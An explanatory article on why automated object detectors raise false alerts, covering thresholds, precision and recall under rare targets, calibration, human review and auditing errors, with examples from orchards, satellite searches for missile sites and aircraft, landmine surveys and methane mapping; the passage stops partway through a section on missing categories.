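# False detections in automated image recognition: their causes, and how context and human review reduce them

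## What an image detector reports and what it leaves out

Object detection is the computer vision task of finding things of a given kind in an image and marking where they are. A program that does this is called a detector. A classifier only names what an image, or part of one, shows. Given an aerial photograph, a classifier might return "car park", while a detector would draw a box around each car. Armies use detectors to find vehicles in drone and satellite pictures, hospitals to find tumours in scans, ecologists to count animals, and farmers to find weeds.

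All of these systems also report objects that are not there, for example by drawing a box labeled "vehicle" around a rock. An alert is a detection that the system passes to a person or machine to act on. A false alert (a false positive in statistics) is an alert where the object sought is absent.

### From labelled images to alerts

Most detectors learn from examples. People draw boxes around the objects in a collection of images and label what each box contains. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, then predicts boxes for the same images. A training procedure measures how much the predictions differ from the human boxes and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the network can place boxes in images that nobody has labelled.

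Asad, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection*, followed these steps with 1,838 orchard photographs, in which people had drawn boxes around 15,309 apples. They trained six detectors on 1,470 of the photographs and evaluated them on 183 others. All six had already been trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and needed only 10 or 50 further passes over the orchard training photographs. The only label on the boxes was "apple", so a detector trained on them cannot report whether the fruit is ripe or who owns the tree.

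Many detectors make predictions at a dense grid of positions across the image. At each position, the network outputs a box and, for each category in its training labels, a score that is usually between 0 and 1. Neighbouring positions often produce boxes for the same object, so a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily.

Satellite pictures can be several thousand pixels wide, more than many detectors can process at once. Software then cuts the picture into overlapping tiles, runs the detector on each tile and merges the boxes. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) describes this procedure for drones at sea. Tiling can itself cause errors. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an object lies across a tile edge. One tile produces a box around the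 whole object, the neighbouring tile produces a box around a fragment, and the two boxes overlap too little for the clean-up step to merge them. The system then reports one object twice, and the second report counts as false.

A detector proposes many more boxes than anyone wants to look at, most of them with low scores. The operator sets a threshold, and only boxes that score above it become alerts. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes that users must set this value before they deploy a detector, and gives 0.5 as an example. Google's machine-learning course warns against using 0.5 when one kind of error is worse than the other, or when the target is rare.

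Raising the threshold removes false alerts, but it also removes real objects. *CAppleNet* (2026) is a detector that finds the stem and calyx ends of apples so that a machine can orient the fruit. At a threshold of 0.60, 96% of its boxes were correct, but it found only 80% of the ends. At 0.70, it found 69%. Its developers chose 0.15, below their software's default of 0.25, because a missed end would be worse for the machine than an occasional false one. Someone who had to send a person to check every alert might well choose a higher threshold.

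### Detectors that take instructions in words

Some newer detectors have no fixed list of categories. The user types a phrase such as "a truck", and the program scores regions of the image by how well they match it. This saves the work of labelling but is somewhat less accurate. Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, tried four such programs on field photographs of cowpea flowers. On an overall accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the best of them reached 0.544 after a long search for good wording, compared with 0.763 for a detector trained on labelled flowers. Scores depended heavily on the wording. One program, OWLv2, scored almost zero with "a flower" and 0.350 with "a closed bud". Lundqvist and colleagues advise against using "a closed bud" in practice because it would also pick out undeveloped flowers and leaf tips.

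These programs' scores are easy to misread as probabilities. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, ran three of the programs on everyday photographs. Grounding DINO gave objects covering less than 32 by 32 pixels a mean score of 0.18 and objects of 96 by 96 pixels or more a mean of 0.52, though the prompts took the same form. Finding half of the small objects required lowering the threshold to 0.13, while 0.48 was low enough to find half of the large ones. A single threshold that suits trucks may therefore exclude the people standing beside them. Vague wording also lowered the scores. The same large objects averaged 0.40 when the prompt named them and 0.19 when it called them "an object".

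A vision-language model is more general than an image detector and answers questions about images in words. A user can ask what sort of place a picture shows and get a paragraph, or ask where the truck is and get the coordinates of a box around it, written as text.

Such a model lacks a good score to go with the box. It assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, but these probabilities only weakly distinguish right boxes from wrong ones. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, tested this on six models and 1,200 descriptions of objects in photographs. Given one right box and one wrong one, the wrong one could be identified from the probabilities in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing. Depending on the model, between 28% and 48% of the errors were boxes with almost no overlap with the right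 place, and about 73% of those covered some other labelled object. A workaround in *DetPO* (2026) is to draw each box on the image and ask the model, yes or no, whether the object is inside. This raised the accuracy of the model tested, Qwen3-VL.

General models have also placed boxes less accurately than specialist programs. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025), GPT-4o did badly at giving coordinates, and Gemini and Qwen2-VL did better but still trailed the specialists. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the gap may have narrowed. *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) found a similar gap and suggests having the vision-language model work out which object the user means and a text-prompted detector draw the box.

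### Counting the outcomes

At any place in an image, the target is either present or absent, and the system either reports it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. A correct alert reports a target that is present, and a false alert reports one that is absent. A miss, or false negative, is a target that is present but not reported. Correct silence is the absence of a report where there is no target. Asad and colleagues give counts for three of these outcomes for one of their detectors, YOLO11n, at a very low threshold of 0.05.

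| | An apple is there | No apple is there |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports an apple | 1,465 correct alerts | 920 false alerts |
| The detector reports nothing | 46 misses | correct silence (no count) |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 1,465 out of 2,385, or 61%. Recall is the share of target objects that the system reports, here 1,465 out of 1,511 apples, or 97%. Doctors call precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity".

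Neither number is much use without the other. A second detector in the same comparison, RT-DETR-L, found 1,466 apples, one more than YOLO11n, but it also produced 5,061 false alerts, for a precision of 22%. Most of the false alerts probably had very low scores, because the two detectors performed almost equally well across all thresholds taken together. An operator who installed RT-DETR-L with a threshold of 0.05 would still have to deal with them all.

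Asad and colleagues accepted a box as correct if the area it shared with a human box was at least half of the total area the two covered, and they allowed one correct box per apple. The 920 false detections therefore include loose boxes around real apples and second boxes on the same apple. The number of boxes that contained no apple must be smaller, though the counts do not show by how much. For YOLO11n and two other detectors, the team also used the same 183 photographs to choose the best version and to measure it, which tends to bias the result in the other direction by making the detector look more accurate.

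The empty cell can't be filled because an orchard photograph has no countable number of places without an apple. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes this count as ill-defined for detection. The places can be counted only if someone divides the scene into units, such as tiles, and the count then depends on the division. Suppose a survey has 10,000 tiles and ten of them contain a vehicle. A program that never reports anything is right about 9,990 tiles, so it is 99.9% accurate. To interpret an accuracy figure in a detector's brochure, a buyer needs to know what the seller counted.

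Prevalence is the share of the images or places searched that contain the target. In the orchard collection, 1,822 of the 1,838 photographs contained at least one apple, a prevalence of 99%. In the invented survey, the prevalence is one tile in a thousand. Precision falls as the target gets rarer, even if the detector stays the same, so a precision figure from an orchard full of apples does not apply to a search for something scarce.

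### Context

Context is information beyond the pixels of the object itself. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, gives the example of a blurred keyboard. It is hard to recognise when cut out of the picture, but it is probably a keyboard if it is on a desk, in front of a monitor and next to a mouse. Such surroundings are the kind of context that lies in the same image.

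Earlier images can also help identify what is in a picture. One system in the review recognised a wildebeest in a blurry frame with the help of other frames spread over a month. Place and season change what an image is likely to show. A lion in a city street is improbable, for example, and researchers have used the date and location of photographs to improve the identification of birds. Other sensors can detect differences that an ordinary camera does not. Living plants reflect near-infrared light strongly and absorb red light, so a camera that records both can help to tell a field from a green roof.

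The remaining kind is records of what a thing is used for, such as a land register, a list of schools, a patient's file or a farmer's planting plan. Detection researchers seem to have paid less attention to this kind. Jamali and colleagues list semantic, spatial, temporal, scale and spectral context as the five types most used in computer vision, and none of them covers a building's registered use. The older *Lifting GIS Maps into Strong Geometric Context for Scene Understanding* (2015) comes fairly close. It combined map data with photographs of a university campus and improved pedestrian detection, but the maps supplied the positions of buildings and pavements and did not record who used the buildings.

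An ordinary detector gets the surroundings as part of the image, but someone has to build a system to supply the other four kinds of context.

### Three ways an alert can be wrong

A detector can misidentify an object, as when it reports a rock as a vehicle. It can also identify an object correctly while the people who act on the alert misinterpret it, for example by taking a civilian truck for a military one. An alert can also be out of date if the scene has changed since the camera took the picture.

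A better camera affects these errors differently, as an invented example shows. A satellite picture shows a walled plot at the edge of a town, with a long building, a yard and two dark rectangles near the gate. Each pixel covers half a metre of ground, so a truck seven metres long and two and a half metres wide takes up 14 pixels by 5. The detector returns two alerts for "truck". A database already holds a third alert from two years earlier, when the same detector labelled the long building "barracks".

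Now suppose that a drone photographs the plot at ten centimetres per pixel. Each rectangle is 70 pixels by 25, which is enough detail to show that one of them has a ragged outline and no cab, and is a rock. Becker and colleagues measured a similar effect on real drone pictures. When they trained and ran detectors on images 2,048 pixels wide instead of 1,280, average precision (a summary of precision and recall over all thresholds) rose by 3.8 to 5.3 points out of 100 for all seven detectors that they could train at the larger size. Their typical picture was only about 1,360 pixels wide, so for many pictures the larger size added no detail from the camera, and enlarging the objects evidently helped by itself.

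The other rectangle really is a truck. It delivers flour, but the army drives the same model. A sharper image would help if the truck had a bakery's name on its roof, but the roof is plain, so even one centimetre per pixel would not distinguish it from an army truck. Earlier images might show it arriving every morning from a mill, and a delivery record would confirm the flour deliveries directly.

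The army left the long building a year ago, and a school moved in. A sharper version of the two-year-old picture would still show a barracks. A new picture might show a painted playground, or it might show the same wall, roof and yard as before. Schools also have no standard appearance. Jamali and colleagues use them as their example of a category whose members look very different from one image to the next. The local education office's list of schools would confirm what the building is now, if the list were up to date.

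Precision and recall, as usually measured, reflect only wrong-object errors. Researchers compare the detector's boxes with boxes that a person drew on the same picture, so the flour truck and the barracks in the old photograph both count as correct alerts. Someone acting on the alerts could therefore go to the wrong building even if the detector scored 100% on both measures.

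## Estimating and measuring how many alerts are false

Before installing a detector, an operator can estimate its precision from its recall, its false-alert rate, and the prevalence of the target. The false-alert rate is the share of empty places that the system reports as containing the target. It is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, which is often far larger.

### Working out precision in advance

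For a search divided into tiles, recall times prevalence gives the share of tiles that produce a correct alert. The false-alert rate times the share of empty tiles gives the share that produce a false one. These two shares give the precision:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alert rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose that 20 tiles out of 1,000,000 hold a target, and that the detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alert rate of 0.1% per empty tile. It reports 19 of the targets and about 1,000 of the 999,980 empty tiles, so its precision is 19 out of 1,019, or 1.9%. Precision is this low because there are about 50,000 empty tiles for every target. For half of its alerts to be correct, the detector could raise only 19 false alerts in the whole search, a rate of 0.0019%.

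The usual remedy is to check each alert again, with another program or a person. This helps less when the check makes the same mistakes as the detector. The table compares two checks that both keep 97% of the correct alerts.

| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| With a check that removes 95% of false alerts | 18.4 | 50 | 27% |
| With a check that removes 50% of false alerts | 18.4 | 500 | 3.6% |

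The best measure of a check is the share of the detector's false alerts that it removes. A seller could truthfully advertise the weaker check as removing 95% of empty tiles, because most empty tiles show fields and forest, which are easy to reject. In use, however, the only empty tiles the check receives are those the detector wrongly flagged. If both programs were trained on the same images, they may well make the same mistake on a round water tank.

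Precision figures from tests need similar care, because many developers test on equal numbers of pictures with and without the target. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that searches satellite radar pictures for internal waves, which travel below the sea surface and leave bands of rough and smooth water above. A classifier picks out likely pictures and experts check them. At the same threshold and with the same recall of 96%, 79% of the classifier's alerts were correct on a half-and-half mix, and 19% were correct on the service's own mix, in which roughly one picture in twenty shows a wave. Both figures come from pictures the experts had already checked, with the half-and-half figure obtained by reweighting, so almost all of the drop is due to waves being rarer in the service's own mix.

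A buyer can do this conversion with the precision and recall given in a brochure. If half the test images contain the target, the false-alert rate equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision, which is 25% for the wave classifier. At that rate and a prevalence of 5%, the formula for precision gives 17%, close to what the experts found.

### Missile sites and aircraft

A real search resembled the invented tile example. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) searched 88,643 square kilometres of south-east China in satellite pictures with one-metre pixels. They trained a classifier on 94 Chinese missile sites outside the search area and ran it on 19.7 million heavily overlapping squares, each 256 metres wide. Without overlap, about 1.35 million squares would have covered the area, which contained 16 missile sites,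 or about 12 per million squares.

The classifier gave 9,278 squares a score above 0.99. Another program merged neighbouring squares into 2,079 candidate places. Only 15 of these were real sites, a precision of 0.7%. The classifier also gave the sixteenth site a score of 0.99999, but in only one square, and the merging program discarded isolated squares. Recall for the whole system was therefore 15 out of 16, or 94%.

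Four people who had never analysed satellite pictures then reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes, little more than a second per candidate. On average they accepted 86% of the 16 sites, and none of them accepted more than one false candidate. Three students with several hundred hours of experience searched the same area without the classifier. They found 85% of the sites but needed about 57 hours, 81 times as long. This comparison leaves out about 13 hours of computer processing and the work of preparing the training pictures.

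Human review worked very well as a second check here, probably because most of the false candidates looked nothing like a missile site to a person. The reviewers' task was also fairly easy because they did not have to judge whether a site was in use. Marcum and colleagues counted inactive sites as correct, since people often cannot tell from a single picture whether a site is active.

Their test overestimated the number of false alerts. The false-alert rate they report at the 0.99 threshold, 1.6%, would have meant about 315,000 false detections over 19.7 million squares, more than thirty times the number they got. The test set contained only 376 empty pictures, so 1.6% amounts to six of them. The rate is also inconsistent with the 0.3% they report at a threshold of 0.5, because raising a threshold cannot add false alerts. They may have counted an empty picture as an error unless the classifier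 was 99% sure that it was empty. In any case, the true rate was below one in 2,000, which is too low to measure with 376 pictures.

Searches for aircraft around airports have had much higher precision. In *Measuring economic activity from space*, Pamplona Segundo, Pinto and colleagues (2021) counted aircraft in flight near Europe's 30 busiest airports to track the collapse of air traffic during the pandemic. They looked at every detection around the 15 airports they had used for training, in pictures from earlier years, and found that 410 of 25,747 (1.6%) were false. Around the other 15 airports, 616 of 30,958 (2.0%) were false.

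Precision was 98% partly because aircraft are common near airports. The team's averages imply about three correct detections per picture. If aircraft had been a thousand times rarer and the number of false alerts had stayed at 410, there would have been only about 25 correct detections, and precision would have been 6%.

Prevalence explains only part of the contrast with the missile search. By a rough calculation from the team's figures for usable picture area, there were about ten times as many aircraft as missile sites per square kilometre. But the missile search produced about 800 times as many false candidates per square kilometre. An aircraft in flight appears in these pictures as a row of separate coloured spots, because the satellite records red, green and blue light about half a second apart and the aircraft moves in between. Few things on the ground look like that. A missile site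 is a ring of flat pads joined by tracks, and the landscape has many other rings and pads.

### Setting a threshold from the costs of errors

Let p be the probability that the target is really there. Acting on the alert costs, on average, (1 − p) times the cost of a false alert. Ignoring it costs p times the cost of a miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > cost of a false alert / (cost of a false alert + cost of a miss)

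*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) credits this rule to Elkan's 2001 paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. When the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. When a miss is twice as harmful as a false alert, the threshold is one third. People sometimes divide the harm of a false alert by the harm of a miss instead. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, does this in an example where a miss is five times as harmful, and gives a threshold of 1/5 instead of 1/6. The mistake matters little there, but if the two errors were equally harmful, it would give a threshold of 1, so nobody would ever act.

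The threshold for acting on an alert depends on the action. Suppose a missed target costs 200 units and having an analyst look at a false alert costs 1 unit. Looking is then worthwhile above a probability of 1/201, or about 0.5%, so even alerts that are 1.9% likely to be correct deserve a look. If acting means sending out a crew, and a wasted trip costs 100 units, the threshold rises to 100/300, or 33%. The better check's 27% precision is below that, so it would not justify sending a crew to every remaining alert.

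*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) analyzes a system that can dismiss an alert, send it to a person, or act at once. With the same costs and a review that costs 1 unit, the system should dismiss alerts that are less than 0.5% likely to be real, act without review on those more than 99% likely to be real, and send the rest to a person. If review costs enough, the middle range disappears. The calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, so it overstates the value of review.

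Some searches deliberately accept very low precision. *A targeted, parallax-based search for Planet Nine* (2025) looked for a hypothetical planet beyond Neptune using loose criteria, because the team judged missing the planet to be worse than extra false alerts. They examined 939 candidates by eye, a small effort for the chance of finding a planet, and rejected them all. Most were chance pairs of spurious points of light, and cosmic rays were the next largest cause. The two errors are harder to weigh when they can't be measured in the same unit, as when a false alert could lead to someone's death. But a commander who acts only when an alert is at least 90% likely to be correct is still implicitly treating a false alert as nine times as bad as a miss.

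### From scores to probabilities

The cost rule needs probabilities, but a detector's scores may not be accurate probabilities. Scores are calibrated if they match the share of detections that are correct, so that about 30% of detections scoring 0.3 are correct. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical example with a threshold of one third. For a group of patients whose true probability of disease is 40%, an overconfident model gives 23%. The group falls below the threshold, so the clinic misses every case in it, even though the threshold was right.

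Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate on a set of tiles of which half contain targets, and it gives a tile 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. In the million-tile search, the odds of a target before anyone looks are 1 to 50,000 instead of 1 to 1, so the operator has to divide the classifier's odds by 50,000, which leaves a probability of 0.2%. To select tiles with a probability above 0.5%, the operator needs a score threshold of about 0.996. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives a threshold rule that combines this correction with how serious each kind of error is. The correction is valid only if the mix alone has changed, and targets and empty ground look the same as they did in calibration.

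Pinelo and colleagues point out that corrections like this move the threshold but cannot raise precision at a given recall, because they leave the pictures in the same order. The wave service considered raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, which would cut false alerts on the checked pictures from 26,472 to 6,193 and raise precision from 19% to 46%, but lower recall from 96% to 82%. Getting higher precision without missing more waves required a better classifier.

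Choosing a threshold requires pictures of the target that the detector has not trained on, but only a handful of pictures may exist if the target is rare. A developer can train the detector on all the real pictures and set the threshold with artificial ones, made by inserting a 3D model of the target into pictures of ordinary ground. The developer then lowers the threshold until the detector finds, say, 95% of the artificial targets. If real targets are harder to see than artificial ones, the detector will find fewer than 95% of them.

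### Measuring a system in use

Checking alerts measures precision if the reviewer checks all of them or a random sample. The wave service's experts mostly saw the pictures with the highest scores. Those alerts are the most likely to be correct, so Pinelo and colleagues think their precision figures are too high for the full stream of pictures. They could not correct for this afterwards because fixed rules determined which pictures the experts saw, and some pictures had no chance of being selected. They recommend making selection for the queue partly random.

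Checking alerts cannot measure recall, because the missed targets are all in places the system did not flag. Suppose an operator looks for misses by checking 500 random unflagged tiles and finds no targets. If 0.6% of the unflagged tiles held a target, a sample of 500 would still contain none about one time in twenty, so the operator cannot rule out a miss rate of 0.6% at 95% confidence. (For a sample of n tiles with no targets, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.) In a search of a million tiles, that rate would mean about 6,000 missed targets.

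The random sample of 500 unflagged tiles is useless for a search with 20 targets. Even if the detector had missed all 20, there would be a 99% chance that the sample included none of them. If it missed only one, the operator would have to check 95% of the unflagged tiles to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Sampling works better when targets are more common. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes estimating the recall of a document search from two random samples, one from the documents the search returned and one from the rest. Each sample is used to estimate the number of relevant documents in its group, and recall is calculated from the two estimates. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes dividing items into bands by a classifier's score and sampling each band separately. Reviewers can then spend most of their time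 on the bands where the answer is uncertain. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because a person decides every sampled case.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also sample likely errors more often within each band, and give them less weight in the total to compensate. They used this method to estimate the overall error rates of several classifiers. For one that misread 1% of handwritten digits, checking 100 images gave an estimate with about a ninth of the squared error of plain random sampling. The gain was smaller on most of their other data, and a simpler method did better on some of it.

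These methods help most if missed targets score just below the threshold. Many do. Of 2,587 waves that the wave service's newer classifier missed, all but seven scored above 0.01. But the experts had mainly looked at high-scoring pictures, so waves with very low scores are probably underrepresented. A missile site that a detector scores at zero is hard to find because a million other tiles also score zero.

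To test a detector on rare targets, an operator needs places where the answer is already known. Marcum and colleagues had a list of 14 missile sites in their search area, and people searching by eye found two more. Any site that nobody had listed or noticed would be missing from the count. Estimates from so few targets are also imprecise. Finding 15 out of 16 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true recall as low as 74%. To show that its recall is at least 95%, a detector would have to find 59 known targets without a miss.

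Independent records can serve the same purpose. Pamplona Segundo and colleagues compared their aircraft counts with public flight-tracking data. Their counts were lower by an average of 0.8 aircraft at the airports used for training and 1.4 at the others, which they take as roughly the number of misses per picture. Some of those aircraft were under cloud or too small to see, and the tracking data was also incomplete. Even so, the system, which had 98% precision, evidently missed a fair number of aircraft.

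When there are too few known targets, an operator can plant artificial ones. *On the completeness and reliability of visual source extraction* (2025) describes a test in which an astronomer inserted 4,232 artificial signals into 8,500 blocks of telescope data and then searched the blocks by eye. His recall ranged from 0% for the faintest, narrowest signals to 100% for the strong, wide ones. Planted targets therefore need to cover the range of difficulty that the operator expects, and a separate recall figure for each level of difficulty is more useful than an average. The experiment also shows that planted targets can test human searchers as well as software.

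These measurements can go out of date quickly. The wave service's newer classifier had a precision of 93% and a recall of 83% on a sealed test set with a realistic prevalence. On pictures that experts reviewed in roughly the next ten days, the false-alert rate at the same threshold rose from 0.34% to 1.0%, and precision at that prevalence fell to 81%. In use, from late July to late August 2026, precision was 79% and recall was 67%. Waves were more common among the reviewed pictures than in the sealed test, which should have raised precision, so the classifier had become worse at telling waves from other things. Pinelo and colleagues now advise checking the threshold against recent pictures before each deployment and at regular intervals afterwards.

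## Sorting false alerts by cause: look-alikes, sensor faults and missing categories

Two systems with the same precision may need different fixes. Extra training pictures can teach a detector to ignore water tanks, but they cannot remove ghost echoes from a radar image. Before changing anything, an operator should look through a batch of false alerts and work out what caused them.

### How to carry out an audit

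The audit starts with a random sample of alerts that reviewers rejected with the system at its usual threshold. A hundred alerts are enough for a rough estimate. If 40 share a cause, that cause probably accounts for 30% to 50% of all rejected alerts. Picking the most striking mistakes would distort the count.

The auditor first checks that each alert is false. A second box around a real apple, for example, is a duplicate that a better clean-up step should remove. Some rejected alerts may be correct, if the reviewers relied on an incomplete list of targets. In *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2025) searched aerial pictures of France for biogas plants and found some that existing databases lacked. A reviewer who checked the alerts only against those databases would have counted these plants as mistakes.

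Next, the auditor writes down what each false alert showed, in plain words such as "round water tank" or "bright stripe along the flight path", along with the alert's score, place, date and source image. When the auditor can't tell what the image shows, "unknown" is a better entry than a guess. Linking repeated alerts also helps, since the same roof can set off a detector on every flight.

The auditor then assigns each alert to a cause.

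| Cause | How to recognise it | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike | Something is there, and its shape, texture or colour closely matches the target's | Add examples to the training pictures; if people can't tell the two apart either, get a better image or other information |
| Sensor or processing fault | Another picture shows nothing there, or the pattern follows the sensor's path or grid | Correct the processing, or set affected images aside |
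| Missing category | Something is there, of a kind that the training pictures did not include | Add it to the training pictures, with its own label or as background |

These causes overlap. An oil tank mistaken for part of a biogas plant is a look-alike, but oil tanks may also be missing from the training images. If the training images already include plenty of oil tanks, adding more is unlikely to help much. Shortcuts, where a detector responds to the background instead of the object, need separate tests.

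Finally, the auditor counts the false alerts from each cause, and the operator addresses the most common cause that is practical to fix. The operator should then measure both recall and false alerts on images that were not used to make the fix.

### Look-alikes at sea and on land

A detector responds to patterns in pixels, so anything that produces the right pattern can set it off. In satellite radar images, for example, an oil slick appears as a dark patch because oil damps the small ripples that scatter radar waves back to the satellite. *SAR-Based Marine Oil Spill Detection Using the DeepSegFusion Architecture* (2026) lists ship wakes, areas of low wind, internal waves and films produced by living organisms as look-alikes. Internal waves, which the wave service wants to find, are therefore false alerts for someone looking for oil.

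Other measurements can help when a radar image is ambiguous. Mineral oil and natural films both show up in moderate wind, so *Structured pathways in the turbulence organizing recent oil spill events* (2024) used wind data and ocean-colour images to tell them apart.

*Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (Bue, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in detecting methane. The gas is invisible but absorbs sunlight at certain infrared wavelengths. An instrument on an aircraft or satellite measures the reflected light at many wavelengths, and software uses these measurements to map the amount of methane above the ground. A leak appears on the map as a connected patch of high values, and a neural network searches for such patches.

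Some roofs, roads, fertilisers and agricultural plastics absorb light much as methane does, so the map shows gas above them where there is none. Bue and colleagues use the term "false enhancements" for these areas and for errors from the instrument and the processing. They estimate that false enhancements make up 1% to 5% of the pixels in a typical picture. Real plumes made up less than 1%, even in surveys aimed at known sources.

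Most of the detector's false alerts came from false methane enhancements with the size and structure of a plume. Even experts can find these hard to distinguish from real plumes on the methane map alone. After a survey flight, scientists therefore compare possible plumes with ordinary colour pictures and detailed maps. If an apparent patch of methane matches the outline of a warehouse roof, the roof probably caused the signal.

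### When the image cannot settle the question

Baur and Nitsche (2025), in *A False-Positive-Centric Framework for Object Detection Disambiguation*, propose a way to judge how well an image can separate targets from look-alikes. Baur works for the Demining Research Community, an American non-profit organisation, and the framework grew out of searching for landmines with drones. A person looks at each known target in the image and gives it one of three grades:

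- A visible anomaly differs from its surroundings but has no recognisable form.
- An identifiable anomaly has a shape, size or feature that fits the target, though other objects may share it.
- A unique identifiable anomaly is very hard to confuse with anything else.

The PMN-1 landmine is a short black cylinder that looks like a hockey puck from above, so its appearance rarely distinguishes it from other objects. A mortar round has a distinctive shape even in a fairly low-resolution image.

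Baur and Nitsche tried the framework on a test field in Oklahoma with 143 inert items, including grenades, mines and projectiles. They used six surveys with colour cameras, five with thermal cameras and one with a multispectral camera, which recorded four separate bands of light. They graded only items visible on the surface, and many gradings cover the same items on different flights or in different bands.

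| Camera | Gradings | Average pixel size | At least visible | At least identifiable | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 382 | 0.27 cm | 100% | 96.6% | 47.6% |
| Thermal | 247 | 0.90 cm | 96.0% | 26.3% | 1.6% |
| Multispectral | 120 | 1.17 cm | 83.3% | 42.5% | 0% |

The colour cameras had smaller pixels, but this does not explain the whole difference. All items were identifiable in colour with 125 pixels on each, but only about 60% were identifiable in thermal images with 200 pixels, because most appeared as warm or cool blobs. Even in colour, about 40% of items were still not unique at 250 pixels, so a sharper camera would not have removed every look-alike.

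The grades depend on who gives them, so Baur and Nitsche also ran pictures of three items through Google's image search and checked the top 25 results. For a projectile shown at 125 by 125 pixels, 17 results were munitions and the other eight were similar-looking objects such as rusty spears and arrowheads. The check is weak because it covers only three items and the search favours common objects, as they acknowledge.

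Their framework gives a simple rule for diagnosing low precision. If most targets are unique in the images, the training is probably at fault, and they suggest training for longer. If few are unique, they argue that neither more data nor a new type of network will solve the problem. They present the link between uniqueness and precision as a hypothesis and did not train a detector to test it. The rule seems sensible, but longer training is only one possible fix, since too few look-alikes in the training pictures can also cause low precision.

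If the images are the problem, flying lower may help. Halving the height puts four times as many pixels on each object. Baur and Nitsche calculate that 90% of mines with an area of 250 square centimetres would be identifiable at 54 pixels per mine, which one common drone camera can capture from about 81 metres. Identifying all of them would take 125 pixels per mine, or a height of about 53 metres. In practice, blur and vegetation would lower both heights. For objects like the PMN-1, the location may be more useful than extra pixels, because a black disc in a known minefield is much more likely to be a mine than one in a supermarket.

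### Sensor and processing faults

Some false alerts occur where there is no object. In *Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack* (2022), Palm, Alves and colleagues looked for military vehicles hidden in a Swedish forest, using an airborne radar with wavelengths of several metres. Leaves and small branches barely affect such long waves, so the forest looks almost the same on each flight. Changes between images are therefore likely to be vehicles.

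The team had 24 images, each covering six square kilometres and containing 25 vehicles. The images fell into three groups of eight, each taken from similar directions. Within each group, the vehicles stood at a given location in only two images, so taking the median value of every pixel across the eight images produced a picture of the forest without vehicles. The program subtracted this picture from the image being examined and kept differences more than five standard deviations above the average. It then removed specks and joined fragments of the same object.

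It found 579 of the 600 vehicles, a recall of 97%, and raised 22 false alerts, or 0.15 per square kilometre. The paper's abstract gives 0.11, which does not match the count. Palm and colleagues traced ten of the 22 to "back-lobe structures", which they attribute to the radar system and the way it forms images. A back-lobe is an antenna's unwanted sensitivity to signals from behind. They suggest that these ten are not really false alarms, but a patrol sent to check them would still find no vehicle. They do not explain the other 12.

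An audit of these results should also sort the errors by image. One of the 24 images produced six of the 22 false alerts and ten of the 21 misses. The missed vehicles were mostly small ones with weak echoes, but the detection program did far better on the other five passes over the same arrangement of vehicles. Something about the pass that produced this image evidently made detection harder, and that pass would be worth examining before changing the program.

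The methane maps also contain faults of this sort. The software estimates the normal background separately for each column of the sensor, so a few extreme readings can spoil the estimate for a whole column and produce a line of false methane along the direction of flight. Gas flares can also overload the sensor and produce ripples. According to Bue and colleagues, false methane from surface materials usually follows features visible in a colour picture, while processing faults usually follow the geometry of the sensor. An auditor can often tell the two apart by laying the methane map over the colour picture.

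Better processing can prevent such alerts before the detector runs. EMIT, a NASA instrument in orbit, uses a wider range of wavelengths to estimate methane than the early aircraft surveys did, and its maps contain fewer false enhancements. A detector trained on EMIT data had 82% precision and 59% recall, compared with 49% and 66% for the same type of detector on aircraft data. The comparison is somewhat biased toward EMIT because its test images were all clear and showed plumes that several reviewers had approved. But Bue and colleagues report that applying the newer processing to old aircraft data also reduced false enhancements.

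### Missing categories

A classifier with a fixed list of names has to choose one of them, even for an object that fits none. Suppose its names are "car", "bus" and "truck", and it receives a picture of a combine harvester. It computes a number for each name, say 1 for car, 2 for bus and 6 for truck. A standard formula called softmax converts these numbers into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a name = e^(its number) / sum of e^(number) over all names

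"Truck" gets a 98% share. The shares depend only on the differences between the three numbers, so lowering each by five, to −4, −3 and 1, would still give "truck" 98%. A high share therefore means that "truck" fits much better than "car" or "bus", though it may still fit badly. Raising the threshold to 90% would not stop this alert.

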